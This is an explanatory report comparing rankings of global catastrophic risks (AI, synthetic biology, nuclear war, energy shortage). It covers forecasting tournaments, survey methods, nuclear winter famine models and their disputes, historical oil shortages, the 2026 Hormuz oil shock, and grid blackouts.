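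The commission took its odds of an AI catastrophe from the XPT, so citing both as evidence that AI might end humanity counts one set of forecasts twice. The headline of Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) reads like a new finding, but the AI odds behind it date from before the release of ChatGPT. The commission added an estimate of the health that people would lose, and a comparison with threats such as smoking that forecasters of extinction never consider.

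It also matters which group's odds the commissioners used. On the rough figures above, removing a 3% risk of extinction would save about 9.6 billion DALYs, while removing a 0.4% risk would save about 1.3 billion. Disasters that stop short of extinction would add to both figures. The commission's 10.4 billion is much closer to the first, though the commissioners may have calculated it differently. If they had relied on the superforecasters alone, malicious AI might only just have qualified for the list.

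Some people in the AI industry put the risk far higher. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and who wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anderson notes that this is over three times the AI specialists' figure for the whole century. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 3% over 78 years is about 0.04% a year, so Hubinger's estimate of the yearly risk is more than 25 times as high.

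Anderson also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". His figure is harder to compare because it could include outcomes that most people survive. These individuals are not a representative sample, but their estimates do show that some informed people put the odds higher than the commission does. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published before the launch, described malicious AI as a "wildcard" among the commission's threats, which is fair given how uncertain the figure is.

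### Why synthetic biology has no score of its own

According to Common Dreams, the commission's "malicious use of AI" category covers engineered pathogens, loss of control, autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. All of these share one score, which doesn't show how much of the expected harm comes from biology. If half of it did, listing AI-made pathogens separately would leave two entries of 5.2 billion DALYs each. AI would then fall well below nuclear conflict, even though nobody had changed their estimate of any danger.

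The only other entry for epidemics is "naturally occurring pandemics". An engineered virus that someone made without AI, or that escaped from a laboratory, doesn't fit under either heading. Synthetic biology is missing from the list because of how the commissioners drew up their categories, so its absence doesn't mean they judged the danger to be small.

They left out mirror life for a different reason. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it. Dockrill reports that the commissioners omitted it because nobody has yet created it and it is too early to quantify the danger. Much the same could be said of an AI system that escapes human control, but forecasters had already supplied odds for AI that the commissioners could multiply.

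The entry for nuclear conflict overlaps with the one for AI. A nuclear launch by AI counts as nuclear conflict, but autonomous nuclear weapons also appear among the malicious uses of AI, so the same war could count towards both scores. As evidence that the nuclear risk is real, the commissioners counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about two incidents every three years.

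The commission has no entry for energy shortage, but its account of nuclear conflict includes a failure of food supplies as a consequence of war. Its figures therefore include, under nuclear conflict, some of the deaths that a worldwide breakdown of supply might cause.

### What changes when the horizon changes

The World Economic Forum ranks risks by survey. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, it questioned more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society. Respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also rated how severe each risk on a list would be over the next two years and the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score.

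Armed conflict between or within states ranked second for 2026, fifth over two years and outside the top ten over ten years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" rose from 30th over two years to fifth over ten, the largest change in position for any of the four threats.

The fall of armed conflict from second to fifth is not purely an effect of time. Respondents rated likelihood for 2026 but severity for the two-year and ten-year horizons, so their answers might have differed even for the same year. Between the two-year and ten-year rankings, only the horizon changes. Respondents evidently see war as a danger of the present and AI as a danger of the next decade. The XPT's forecasters similarly put nuclear weapons ahead of AI for 2030 but not always for later dates.

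A threat can rank lower without being less dangerous. If respondents give war the same severity score for both periods but raise their scores for AI, extinction of species and extreme weather, war drops down the list. The ranking also has no fixed threshold for harm, so a respondent could give the top score to a decade of bad harvests because it is the worst thing they expect to happen, even if they don't think it would end civilisation.

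Biological hazards rank outside the top ten for both the next two years and the next ten. The survey divides them between "infectious diseases" and an entry that combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and hazards. A respondent who feared engineered viruses but not chemical weapons had no way to show it. Nuclear war is just as hard to place, since it could come under that entry or under armed conflict.

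Natural resource shortages came sixth over ten years, but the Forum defines this entry as shortages of food and water. Energy has no ranking of its own. It comes under the entries on disruption to supply chains and to infrastructure, where respondents had to consider it together with computer hardware, medical supplies and much else. The sixth place is therefore evidence that respondents expect serious shortages of food and water, but not that they expect shortages of fuel or electricity.

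### The Doomsday Clock, RAND and the UK register

The Doomsday Clock gives a single reading for all dangers together, including nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. Each year, a board of specialists at the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* decides how close to set the clock to midnight, which represents global catastrophe. In January 2026 the board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

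The board sets the clock by judgement, not a formula, and the number of seconds doesn't correspond to a probability. The 85-second setting is a twelfth of the 17 minutes set in 1991, after the end of the Cold War, but that doesn't mean the board considers catastrophe 12 times as likely now. The clock shows whether the board thinks the world has become more dangerous, but not which of the four threats is the worst.

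RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six threats for the US government, as a 2022 act of Congress required. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. For each, the researchers reviewed the evidence on how likely it is, how much harm it could do and how uncertain both are. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the coming decade.

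The assessment groups natural and engineered pandemics together. This makes sense for a government that would need many of the same vaccines and hospitals for either, but it means readers can't use the assessment to compare synthetic biology with AI. Energy shortage was not among the six threats assessed, so its absence from the results doesn't show what the researchers thought of it.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) has a narrower purpose. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger and place it on a grid by its likelihood and its impact on the United Kingdom. They estimate likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and over five years for accidents and natural hazards. A pandemic is among the most serious entries, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, or about 1% to 5.6% a year.

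The register is unusual in covering energy directly. One scenario is a failure of the national electricity transmission system that cuts off power across Great Britain. But officials plan to restore supplies over a matter of days, and a week-long blackout would be a national emergency, not a civilisational collapse. The register's highest band for deaths starts at about 1,000, while the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million, about 800,000 times as many.

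AI is not on the grid, because the government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that it analyses separately from emergencies. War appears in several scenarios, such as an attack on an ally, and the register has no single score for it.

### Same odds, different order

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking even when the underlying forecasts stay the same. The XPT's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one, at 4% against 2.13%. They also thought extinction more likely from AI, at 0.38% against 0.074%. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 800 million people, the minimum, and that extinction kills 8 billion:

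- AI: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 44 million expected deaths
- nuclear weapons: 0.074% × 8 billion + 3.93% × 800 million ≈ 37 million expected deaths

Nuclear weapons rank first by likelihood of catastrophe, but AI ranks first by expected deaths, because the small chance of everyone dying outweighs the larger chance of a tenth of humanity dying. The Lancet Commission's scores for the two threats are in the same order and about as close together.

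The result depends on how many people the smaller catastrophes are assumed to kill. If they killed more than about 1.1 billion on average, nuclear weapons would also come first on expected deaths. Which of the two threats ranks higher can therefore depend on the death toll of a typical nuclear catastrophe, which the tournament's questions didn't settle.

War and AI change rank within the World Economic Forum's survey mostly because respondents are asked about different time horizons. The gaps for synthetic biology and energy shortage are mostly due to how the rankings categorise threats. The table marks where a threat was left out or was included only as part of a broader category.

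| Comparison | Horizon | Unit | Synthetic biology | AI | Energy shortage | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | Chance of a global catastrophe | Fourth, behind natural pathogens | Second | Not asked | Nuclear first; conventional not asked |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | 2025–2100 | Avoidable DALYs, weighted by probability | Only as part of AI | 10.4 billion | Not on the list | Nuclear 9.35 billion; conventional has its own entry |
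| World Economic Forum, 2026 | One, two and ten years | Likelihood for one year, then severity | Only with other weapons or diseases; outside the top ten | 30th over two years, fifth over ten | Only within wider entries | Second for 2026, fifth over two years, outside the top ten over ten |
| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | None stated | Seconds to midnight, for all threats together | Discussed, no rank | Discussed, no rank | No separate assessment | Nuclear discussed, no rank |
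| RAND, 2024 | Coming decade | Review of likelihood, harm and uncertainty | Only as part of pandemics | Assessed | Not asked | Nuclear assessed; conventional not asked |
| UK register, 2025 | Two or five years | Likelihood and impact in the UK | Only within wider scenarios | Not on the grid | Blackout scenario | Several scenarios, no single score |

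## Could a war end civilisation?

War has a longer record than any other threat in the rankings, but nearly all of that record is of conventional war. At its worst, conventional war has killed a few per cent of humanity, and it has destroyed many states without destroying civilisation. A large nuclear war could do far more harm, mostly through famine in countries that were not attacked. The size of that famine depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere, which scientists still dispute.

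### What conventional wars have done

The First World War killed roughly 15 to 20 million people, or about 1% of everyone alive. The Second killed 60 to 80 million, or about 3%. A war that killed 3% of today's population would cause about 250 million deaths, less than a third of the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 800 million deaths within five years. At the Second World War's average pace of about 12 million deaths a year, it would take nearly 70 years to kill that many people.

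Poland lost about a sixth of its people between 1939 and 1945, and for most of that time it had no government in its own territory. It had a working state and economy again within a few years, partly because countries with intact farms and factories sent food and equipment.

Today's wars are much smaller, though they are growing. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in Russia's war in Ukraine, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The programme counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a 2025 total of more than 255,000 deaths. At either rate, five years of killing would be less than a 600th of the XPT's threshold.

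### Are large wars becoming rarer?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war, like other violence, has declined over the long run. Part of his evidence was the "Long Peace" since 1945, in which no world war has broken out. His critics reply that the deadliest wars have always been rare, so a few decades without one are weak evidence of a decline.

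Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this with data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he found that their sizes fit a power law:

Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Here *x* is the number of battle deaths, and α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1.5, which is close to the value that fits the data, wars at least ten times as deadly are about a third as common, and wars at least 100 times as deadly are a tenth as common. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When α is below 2, the average number of deaths per war is not stable, because a single enormous war can cause more deaths than all the others combined.

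Clauset also found that the timing of new wars fits a constant average rate, which makes long quiet periods unsurprising. If a war on the scale of the Second World War had a 1% chance of starting in any year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44%. In a 2018 paper, he calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before statistical tests could distinguish it from luck.

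Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar view from a longer record in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), which covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. The tail is so heavy that the average toll looks infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed the data to remove that ceiling, estimated the tail, and converted the result back into a "shadow mean", an average that allows for wars larger than any so far. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years, for which the data are more reliable. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found that states used force against each other less often after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly.

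Part of the dispute is over how to measure war deaths. Pinker divides them by world population, which has more than tripled since 1945, so a war today counts for less than a third as much as one that killed the same number of people then. This is the right measure for a threshold of 10% of humanity. But he describes a fall in typical violence, and only the very largest wars could reach that threshold.

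Taken literally, the power law implies that a war that kills 800 million people is about a third as frequent as one the size of the Second World War. With one war of that size in 181 years, we would expect a war that kills 800 million about every 600 years, which gives about an 11% chance of one by 2100. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single event, applies a formula for battle deaths to deaths of all kinds, and extends the curve far beyond any war on record. It also does not account for how a war could kill so many people so quickly, which would almost certainly require nuclear weapons.

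### From explosions to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, describes the process step by step. The flash from an explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings, although it can also blow flames out. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air and smoke upwards.

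The effect on the climate depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight. The land cools, rainfall changes and harvests fail. Countries then have to decide whether to keep exporting food.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists published the best-known estimates of the resulting famine. They modelled six wars, each lasting a week. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is between Russia and the United States with its allies. The last column shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

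| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed by the explosions | Without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
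| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, average calorie production from the main crops falls by 7%, more than any drop since records began in 1961. In the largest, production falls by about 90% three to four years after the war, and average temperatures over farmland drop by up to 14.8°C.

Famine causes most of the deaths in every row. The explosions in the largest war kill about 5% of humanity, half the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe. The collapse of power, medicine and food distribution in the bombed countries might push the toll past 10% without a nuclear winter, but billions would die far from the fighting only if soot caused one.

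They also depend on what governments do. The last column assumes that all international food trade stops, that people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year, and that farmers still give livestock half their usual feed. If the survivors instead ate all the animal feed themselves, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Nobody expects such perfect sharing, but a war between India and Pakistan might starve anywhere from almost nobody to 2.5 billion people, depending on how the rest of the world responds.

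The estimates are biased upward because the team did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops or for foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. They are also biased downward because the team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light.

The modelled wars may be unrealistically large. India and Pakistan have about 350 warheads between them, so they could not fight the 500-weapon war today. The National Academies' committee suggested that future studies use 150 warheads for a regional war and 2,000 for a large one. It also thought that countries would probably use about half their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use everything. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes of it, which falls between the last two rows of the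 table.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, think much less soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, published in 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated the explosions and fires, as well as the climate effects, of a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

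They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how high-altitude soot affects the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would burn in a bombed city.

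The climate scientist Alan Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had stopped the simulation too soon. They also pointed out that the model left out latent heat, which water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat makes a smoke plume rise higher.

The Los Alamos team answered each point in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran new simulations with different amounts of fuel, said that their wind was too light to prevent a firestorm, and argued that most of the soot capable of rising high does so early on. They agreed that no firestorm had formed in their simulation, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They also conceded that latent heat needed more research. Atmospheric scientists later compared dry and moist plumes, found that moisture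 makes smoke rise much higher, and warned against using dry simulations for this purpose. This finding weakens the Los Alamos case but does not affect the argument about concrete buildings.

A third group, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burns. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) reports simulations of the same 100-weapon war. When the fires burned 1 gram of material per square centimetre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and the world did not cool. At 16 grams, with 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier studies. Surveys of the fuel in likely target cities could therefore settle part of the dispute.

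Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He sides with the civilian scientists and argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear attack credible, since a country would be deterred from attacking if the resulting cooling would starve its own people. This is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but the Livermore result doesn't clearly support either side.

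The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the groups. It concluded that uncertainty grows at every step, and that the largest gaps in knowledge concern fires, their smoke and how people would respond. The committee also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

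Two studies from 2026 cannot settle the argument because both assume a given amount of soot. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, describes research at the University of Exeter on a nuclear war near the border between Ukraine and Russia. If the war produced 5 million tonnes of soot, the Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1°C on average in the first year, parts of Russia would cool by up to 5°C, and the disruption would last about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried by the soot would fall in the Southern Hemisphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would damage the ozone layer enough to cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, though far fewer deaths than the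 famine estimates.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

In the largest survey on this question, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that the experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A separate sample of the public put the chance at about 10%.

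The experts' figure, spread evenly over 21 years, comes to about 1 in 400 a year, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 2,100. If those rates continued from 2026 to 2100, the total risk would be about 17% using the experts' figure and 3.5% using the superforecasters'.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the XPT's. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2050. A war that kills at least 10 million must be at least as likely as one that kills at least 800 million, yet the later group gave it a lower probability. The later group's forecast period ended five years earlier, the two surveys used different participants, and the medians of small probabilities are unstable. The mismatch suggests that superforecasters' figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

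Participants thought that if such a catastrophe happened, the most likely source was a conflict between Russia and NATO, at 26%. In failsafe reviews, nuclear-armed states look for ways an accidental launch could happen and fix them. Experts thought these reviews would cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters thought 10%. The survey included few people with government or military backgrounds, who may know more about how decisions about nuclear weapons are made.

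### What close calls reveal about the odds

Several times, false alarms or confusion have brought nuclear-armed states close to using their weapons:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and by most accounts another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
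- In November 1979, a training exercise loaded by mistake made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack.
- In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the case used to authorise a nuclear launch.

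A nuclear weapon could also explode by accident. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of the steps needed to detonate before a safety switch stopped it. An explosion there could have killed a great many people without starting a war.

The Lancet Commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The risk of nuclear war over that period depends on the chance that each one would have led to war, which nobody knows. If the chance was 0.1% each time, the total risk was about 2%. At 1% it was about 19%, and at 10% about 89%. The absence of a nuclear war suggests that 10% is too high, but gives little reason to choose between 0.1% and 1%.

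The incidents also differ too much for one probability to fit them all. A close call could mean that war nearly began or that the safeguards worked, and officials may have kept other close calls secret. Improved equipment makes some old failures unlikely to recur, but new systems, including any AI used in nuclear command, can fail in new ways. Counting past incidents is also biased, because after an all-out nuclear war there might be nobody left to count them.

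### What changed in 2025 and 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. The treaty's end matters more for the likelihood of war than for the worst case, since both countries already had enough warheads for the National Academies' largest scenario. Without agreed limits and inspections, each has to guess more about what the other is building.

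Almost every nuclear-armed state is modernising or expanding its arsenal, according to Ross. The new American Sentinel missile should remain in service until about 2075, so nuclear weapons will probably exist for most of the period that the long-range forecasts cover.

States are also fighting each other more often. Uppsala University counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since 1946. They include the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Israel and Iran, and the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, adds fighting between Pakistan and Afghanistan and between Thailand and Cambodia. Of these six, only the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia involved no nuclear-armed state.

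None of them led to the use of a nuclear weapon. Leaders might have shown that they can fight limited wars without using nuclear weapons, or they might be taking the same small risk of disaster more often. The experts and superforecasters gave their estimates before any of this happened.

### Why extinction is much less likely than catastrophe

In the XPT, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about 50 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction. The famine estimates, which are based on a population of 6.7 billion, help to explain the gap. If the largest war killed everyone in the last two columns of the table, with no overlap between them, about a billion people would still be alive. All but about one in 200,000 of them would also have to die before the population fell below 5,000.

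Those survivors would have some places to live. In the models, Australia's wheat harvest changes only slightly because the country stays warm enough for the crop, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. The cooling is worst in the first few years, then slowly fades as soot leaves the stratosphere.

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, considers the worst outcome more plausible. According to the abstract for his lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and environmental changes and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". Toon compares the effects to those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago, though he notes that the asteroid's effects were more extreme. Even if he is right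 about the scale, humans would go extinct only if the famine also reached almost every well-supplied island and community.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

By the late 1950s Hiroshima had more people than before the war, but it recovered with outside help, in a country that still had a government. After a large nuclear war, the countries best able to send help might be in ruins themselves. Recovery would depend heavily on whether any industrial country outside the fighting remained intact.

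A country could break down in a nuclear war even if no bombs fell on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance now depend so closely on one another that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far beyond the blast zones. These failures could overwhelm governments when people most needed them. The National Academies' committee agrees that the links between these systems can spread harm, but adds that they also offer ways to send help.

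Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow enough food for their own people after a major war, though large numbers of refugees might arrive from hungrier countries. But the famine models assume that farmers can still get fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its tractors and trucks run on imported fuel. If imports stopped, it would have to ration its fuel reserves and find substitutes before the reserves ran out, or farm with far less machinery.

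## Could an energy shortage end civilisation?

An energy shortage is very unlikely to kill everyone, but it could cause a collapse if it were widespread and long enough. North Korea lost 3–5% of its people to famine after its cheap oil supplies ended in the 1990s. In 2026 the world went through the largest oil disruption on record, with rationing and very high prices but no collapse. A year without electricity across whole continents would be much more dangerous, though nothing like it has happened. The older fear is that the world will slowly run short of oil, and the best-known forecasts of this have been wrong so far.

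### Three kinds of shortage

"Energy shortage" can mean a sudden loss of fuel, a long failure of the electricity grid, or a slow decline in how much energy people get for each unit they use to obtain it. The damage happens in a different order in each case.

| Kind of shortage | What fails first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of fuel | Road transport, farm machinery, flights | Deliveries of food and fertiliser, then harvests; also electricity, where power stations depend on the missing fuel |
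| Long grid failure | Lights, payments, phones, water pumps and petrol pumps, within hours or days | Hospitals once their diesel runs out, sewage treatment, chilled food and medicine, then factories and farms |
| Slow decline in energy obtained for energy spent | Nothing obvious, but energy production takes up more workers and money | Less investment and repair, then falling industrial output, food supply and public services |

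Fuel shortages and grid failures can cause each other. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and repair crews need fuel to reach broken power lines.

In a sudden shortage, people can only use less energy or draw on stocks. If the shortage develops slowly, they also have time to drill new wells, build other sources of power and replace their cars. A slow decline might remove more energy in the end, so people who debate its effects mostly disagree about whether societies would adapt in time.

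### Countries that lost their oil

A few countries have lost most of their oil supply, though the world never has. Friedrichs (2010), in *Global energy crunch*, used three of these countries to work out how oil importers might react to a permanent decline in supply.

Japan imported 90% of its oil before the Pacific War, and 75–80% of those imports came from California. When the United States imposed a full embargo in July 1941, Japan set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and Borneo, and attacked Pearl Harbor to protect that advance. About 3 million Japanese, roughly 4% of the population, died in the war, as did many more people elsewhere in Asia. By the end, people were digging up pine roots to make fuel. Japan had already invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, so oil was not the only cause of the war. But fear of a shortage made the war much larger before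 the shortage itself had done much harm.

North Korea got most of its oil from the Soviet Union at subsidised prices. Russia ended the subsidy in 1991, and within two years its exports to North Korea had fallen by 90%. Tractors stopped first, and then there was too little fuel to carry coal to the fertiliser plants and power stations, so fertiliser and electricity ran short. Power cuts kept stopping irrigation pumps and electric trains, and the loss of trains made it even harder to move coal, fertiliser and food. Farmers went back to using oxen, which had to be fed, and families burned plant material that would otherwise have enriched the soil.

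North Korea's fertiliser use fell by more than 80% between 1989 and 1998, and its rice and maize harvests fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998. Floods and droughts then turned a food crisis into a famine, which killed an estimated 600,000 to 1 million people between 1995 and 1998. The government kept most of the remaining fuel for the army, and the state survived the partial collapse of its supply systems.

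Cuba lost its Soviet oil at the same time. The CIA estimated that its fuel imports fell by 71% between 1989 and 1993, though the most cautious American estimate is that oil and electricity consumption fell by only 20% up to 1992. Factories stood idle and power cuts were frequent. The average diet fell well below basic needs, and more than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease linked to poor nutrition, but there was no mass starvation. In the summer of 1994, people rioted in Havana and about 35,000 left the island on rafts and small boats.

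Friedrichs gives most of the credit to ordinary Cubans, who relied on relatives and neighbours and grew vegetables on empty city plots. Small private farms also coped better than state farms because they needed less fuel and fewer chemicals. But Cuba had a mild climate, tourists, money from relatives abroad and foreign aid, and its government allowed more private trade. Two countries are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

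If famine killed the same share of people worldwide as it did in North Korea, 240 to 400 million would die, which is below the XPT's threshold of 800 million for a global catastrophe. The toll might be higher, because North Korea eventually received food from countries that still had fuel, and in a worldwide shortage there might be no such countries.

### The oil shock of 2026

The war between Iran, the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, cut fuel supplies to much of the world at once. Most of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas leaves through the Strait of Hormuz. Oil shipments through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million in March, April and May, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The IEA advises industrialised countries on energy and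 coordinates their emergency oil stocks.

Total world supply fell by less, because other producers pumped more and some Gulf oil took other routes. City AM's *IEA warns of 'record' oil drawdown* reported that by April supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, to 95.1 million. That is a loss of about 12%, whereas world production fell by less than 7% in the oil crises of the 1970s.

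Consumption fell by only about 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter. Before the war, the IEA had expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day over the year, and the shock used up this surplus first. Countries and companies then took 3.8 million barrels a day from storage. Together these come close to the amount lost:

3.7 + 3.8 + 5 = 12.5 million barrels a day

The three figures don't cover exactly the same months, but they show how much of the loss never reached consumers. China, which had been stockpiling oil for months, cut its crude imports by 40%. Saudi Arabia sent more than 5 million barrels a day by pipeline to the Red Sea, up from 2 million. The IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, the most ever. That alone would have replaced 23 days of the oil missing from the strait.

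The price of North Sea Dated, a benchmark for crude oil, reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, more than twice its pre-war level. Poorer importers felt the shortage quickly. Pakistan closed its schools for two weeks, halved fuel allowances for government departments and moved public offices to a four-day week (Euronews, 2026). Sri Lanka rationed fuel (e-mc2.gr, *Drive slower, work from home and ditch the tie*). *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted nearly 200 emergency policies in at least 60 countries by 8 April, and the IEA later listed 109 countries that had taken energy measures.

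Recovery was uneven. A peace agreement reopened the strait in June, but fighting escalated again on 7–8 July (Harvey, 2026, *Iran escalation could threaten 2027 oil market surplus, IEA says*), and the strait was soon effectively closed again. In July the Gulf still produced 8.3 million barrels a day less than before the war, according to The National's *Iran war drives IEA to deepest cut in 2026 oil supply forecast* (2026). By October, world supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day. The price of North Sea Dated crude fell from $136 in early October to around $93 in November, although diesel in Europe still cost 77% more than before the war (Financial Express, *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus*).

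World oil stocks had meanwhile fallen by 462 million barrels, and those on land were at their lowest since at least 2016, according to Libnanews' *Oil*. The world would therefore have smaller reserves to draw on in a second shock of the same size. Some of the harm may also come later. More than 30% of the world's trade in urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Farmers who go without it harvest less the following season. Even so, the world economy was well able to survive a 12% loss of oil, though this reveals little about whether it could survive a loss of 50%, or one that lasted for years.

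### When the grid fails

Large blackouts usually end within days. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Operators were able to restore the grid in about 16 hours because the equipment was mostly undamaged.

Texas came closer to a long failure in February 2021. A severe cold spell froze gas wells and power stations just as people turned up their heating, so operators had to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand. About 4.5 million customers lost power, some of them for four days, and more than 14 million people had their water supply disrupted as pumps stopped and pipes burst. The state counted 246 deaths. The power cuts also made the electricity shortage worse by shutting down equipment that supplied gas to power stations.

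Federal investigators found that the Texas grid's frequency stayed dangerously low for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, power stations would have begun disconnecting automatically to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have shut down. Restarting it could have taken weeks, because most power stations need electricity from outside to start.

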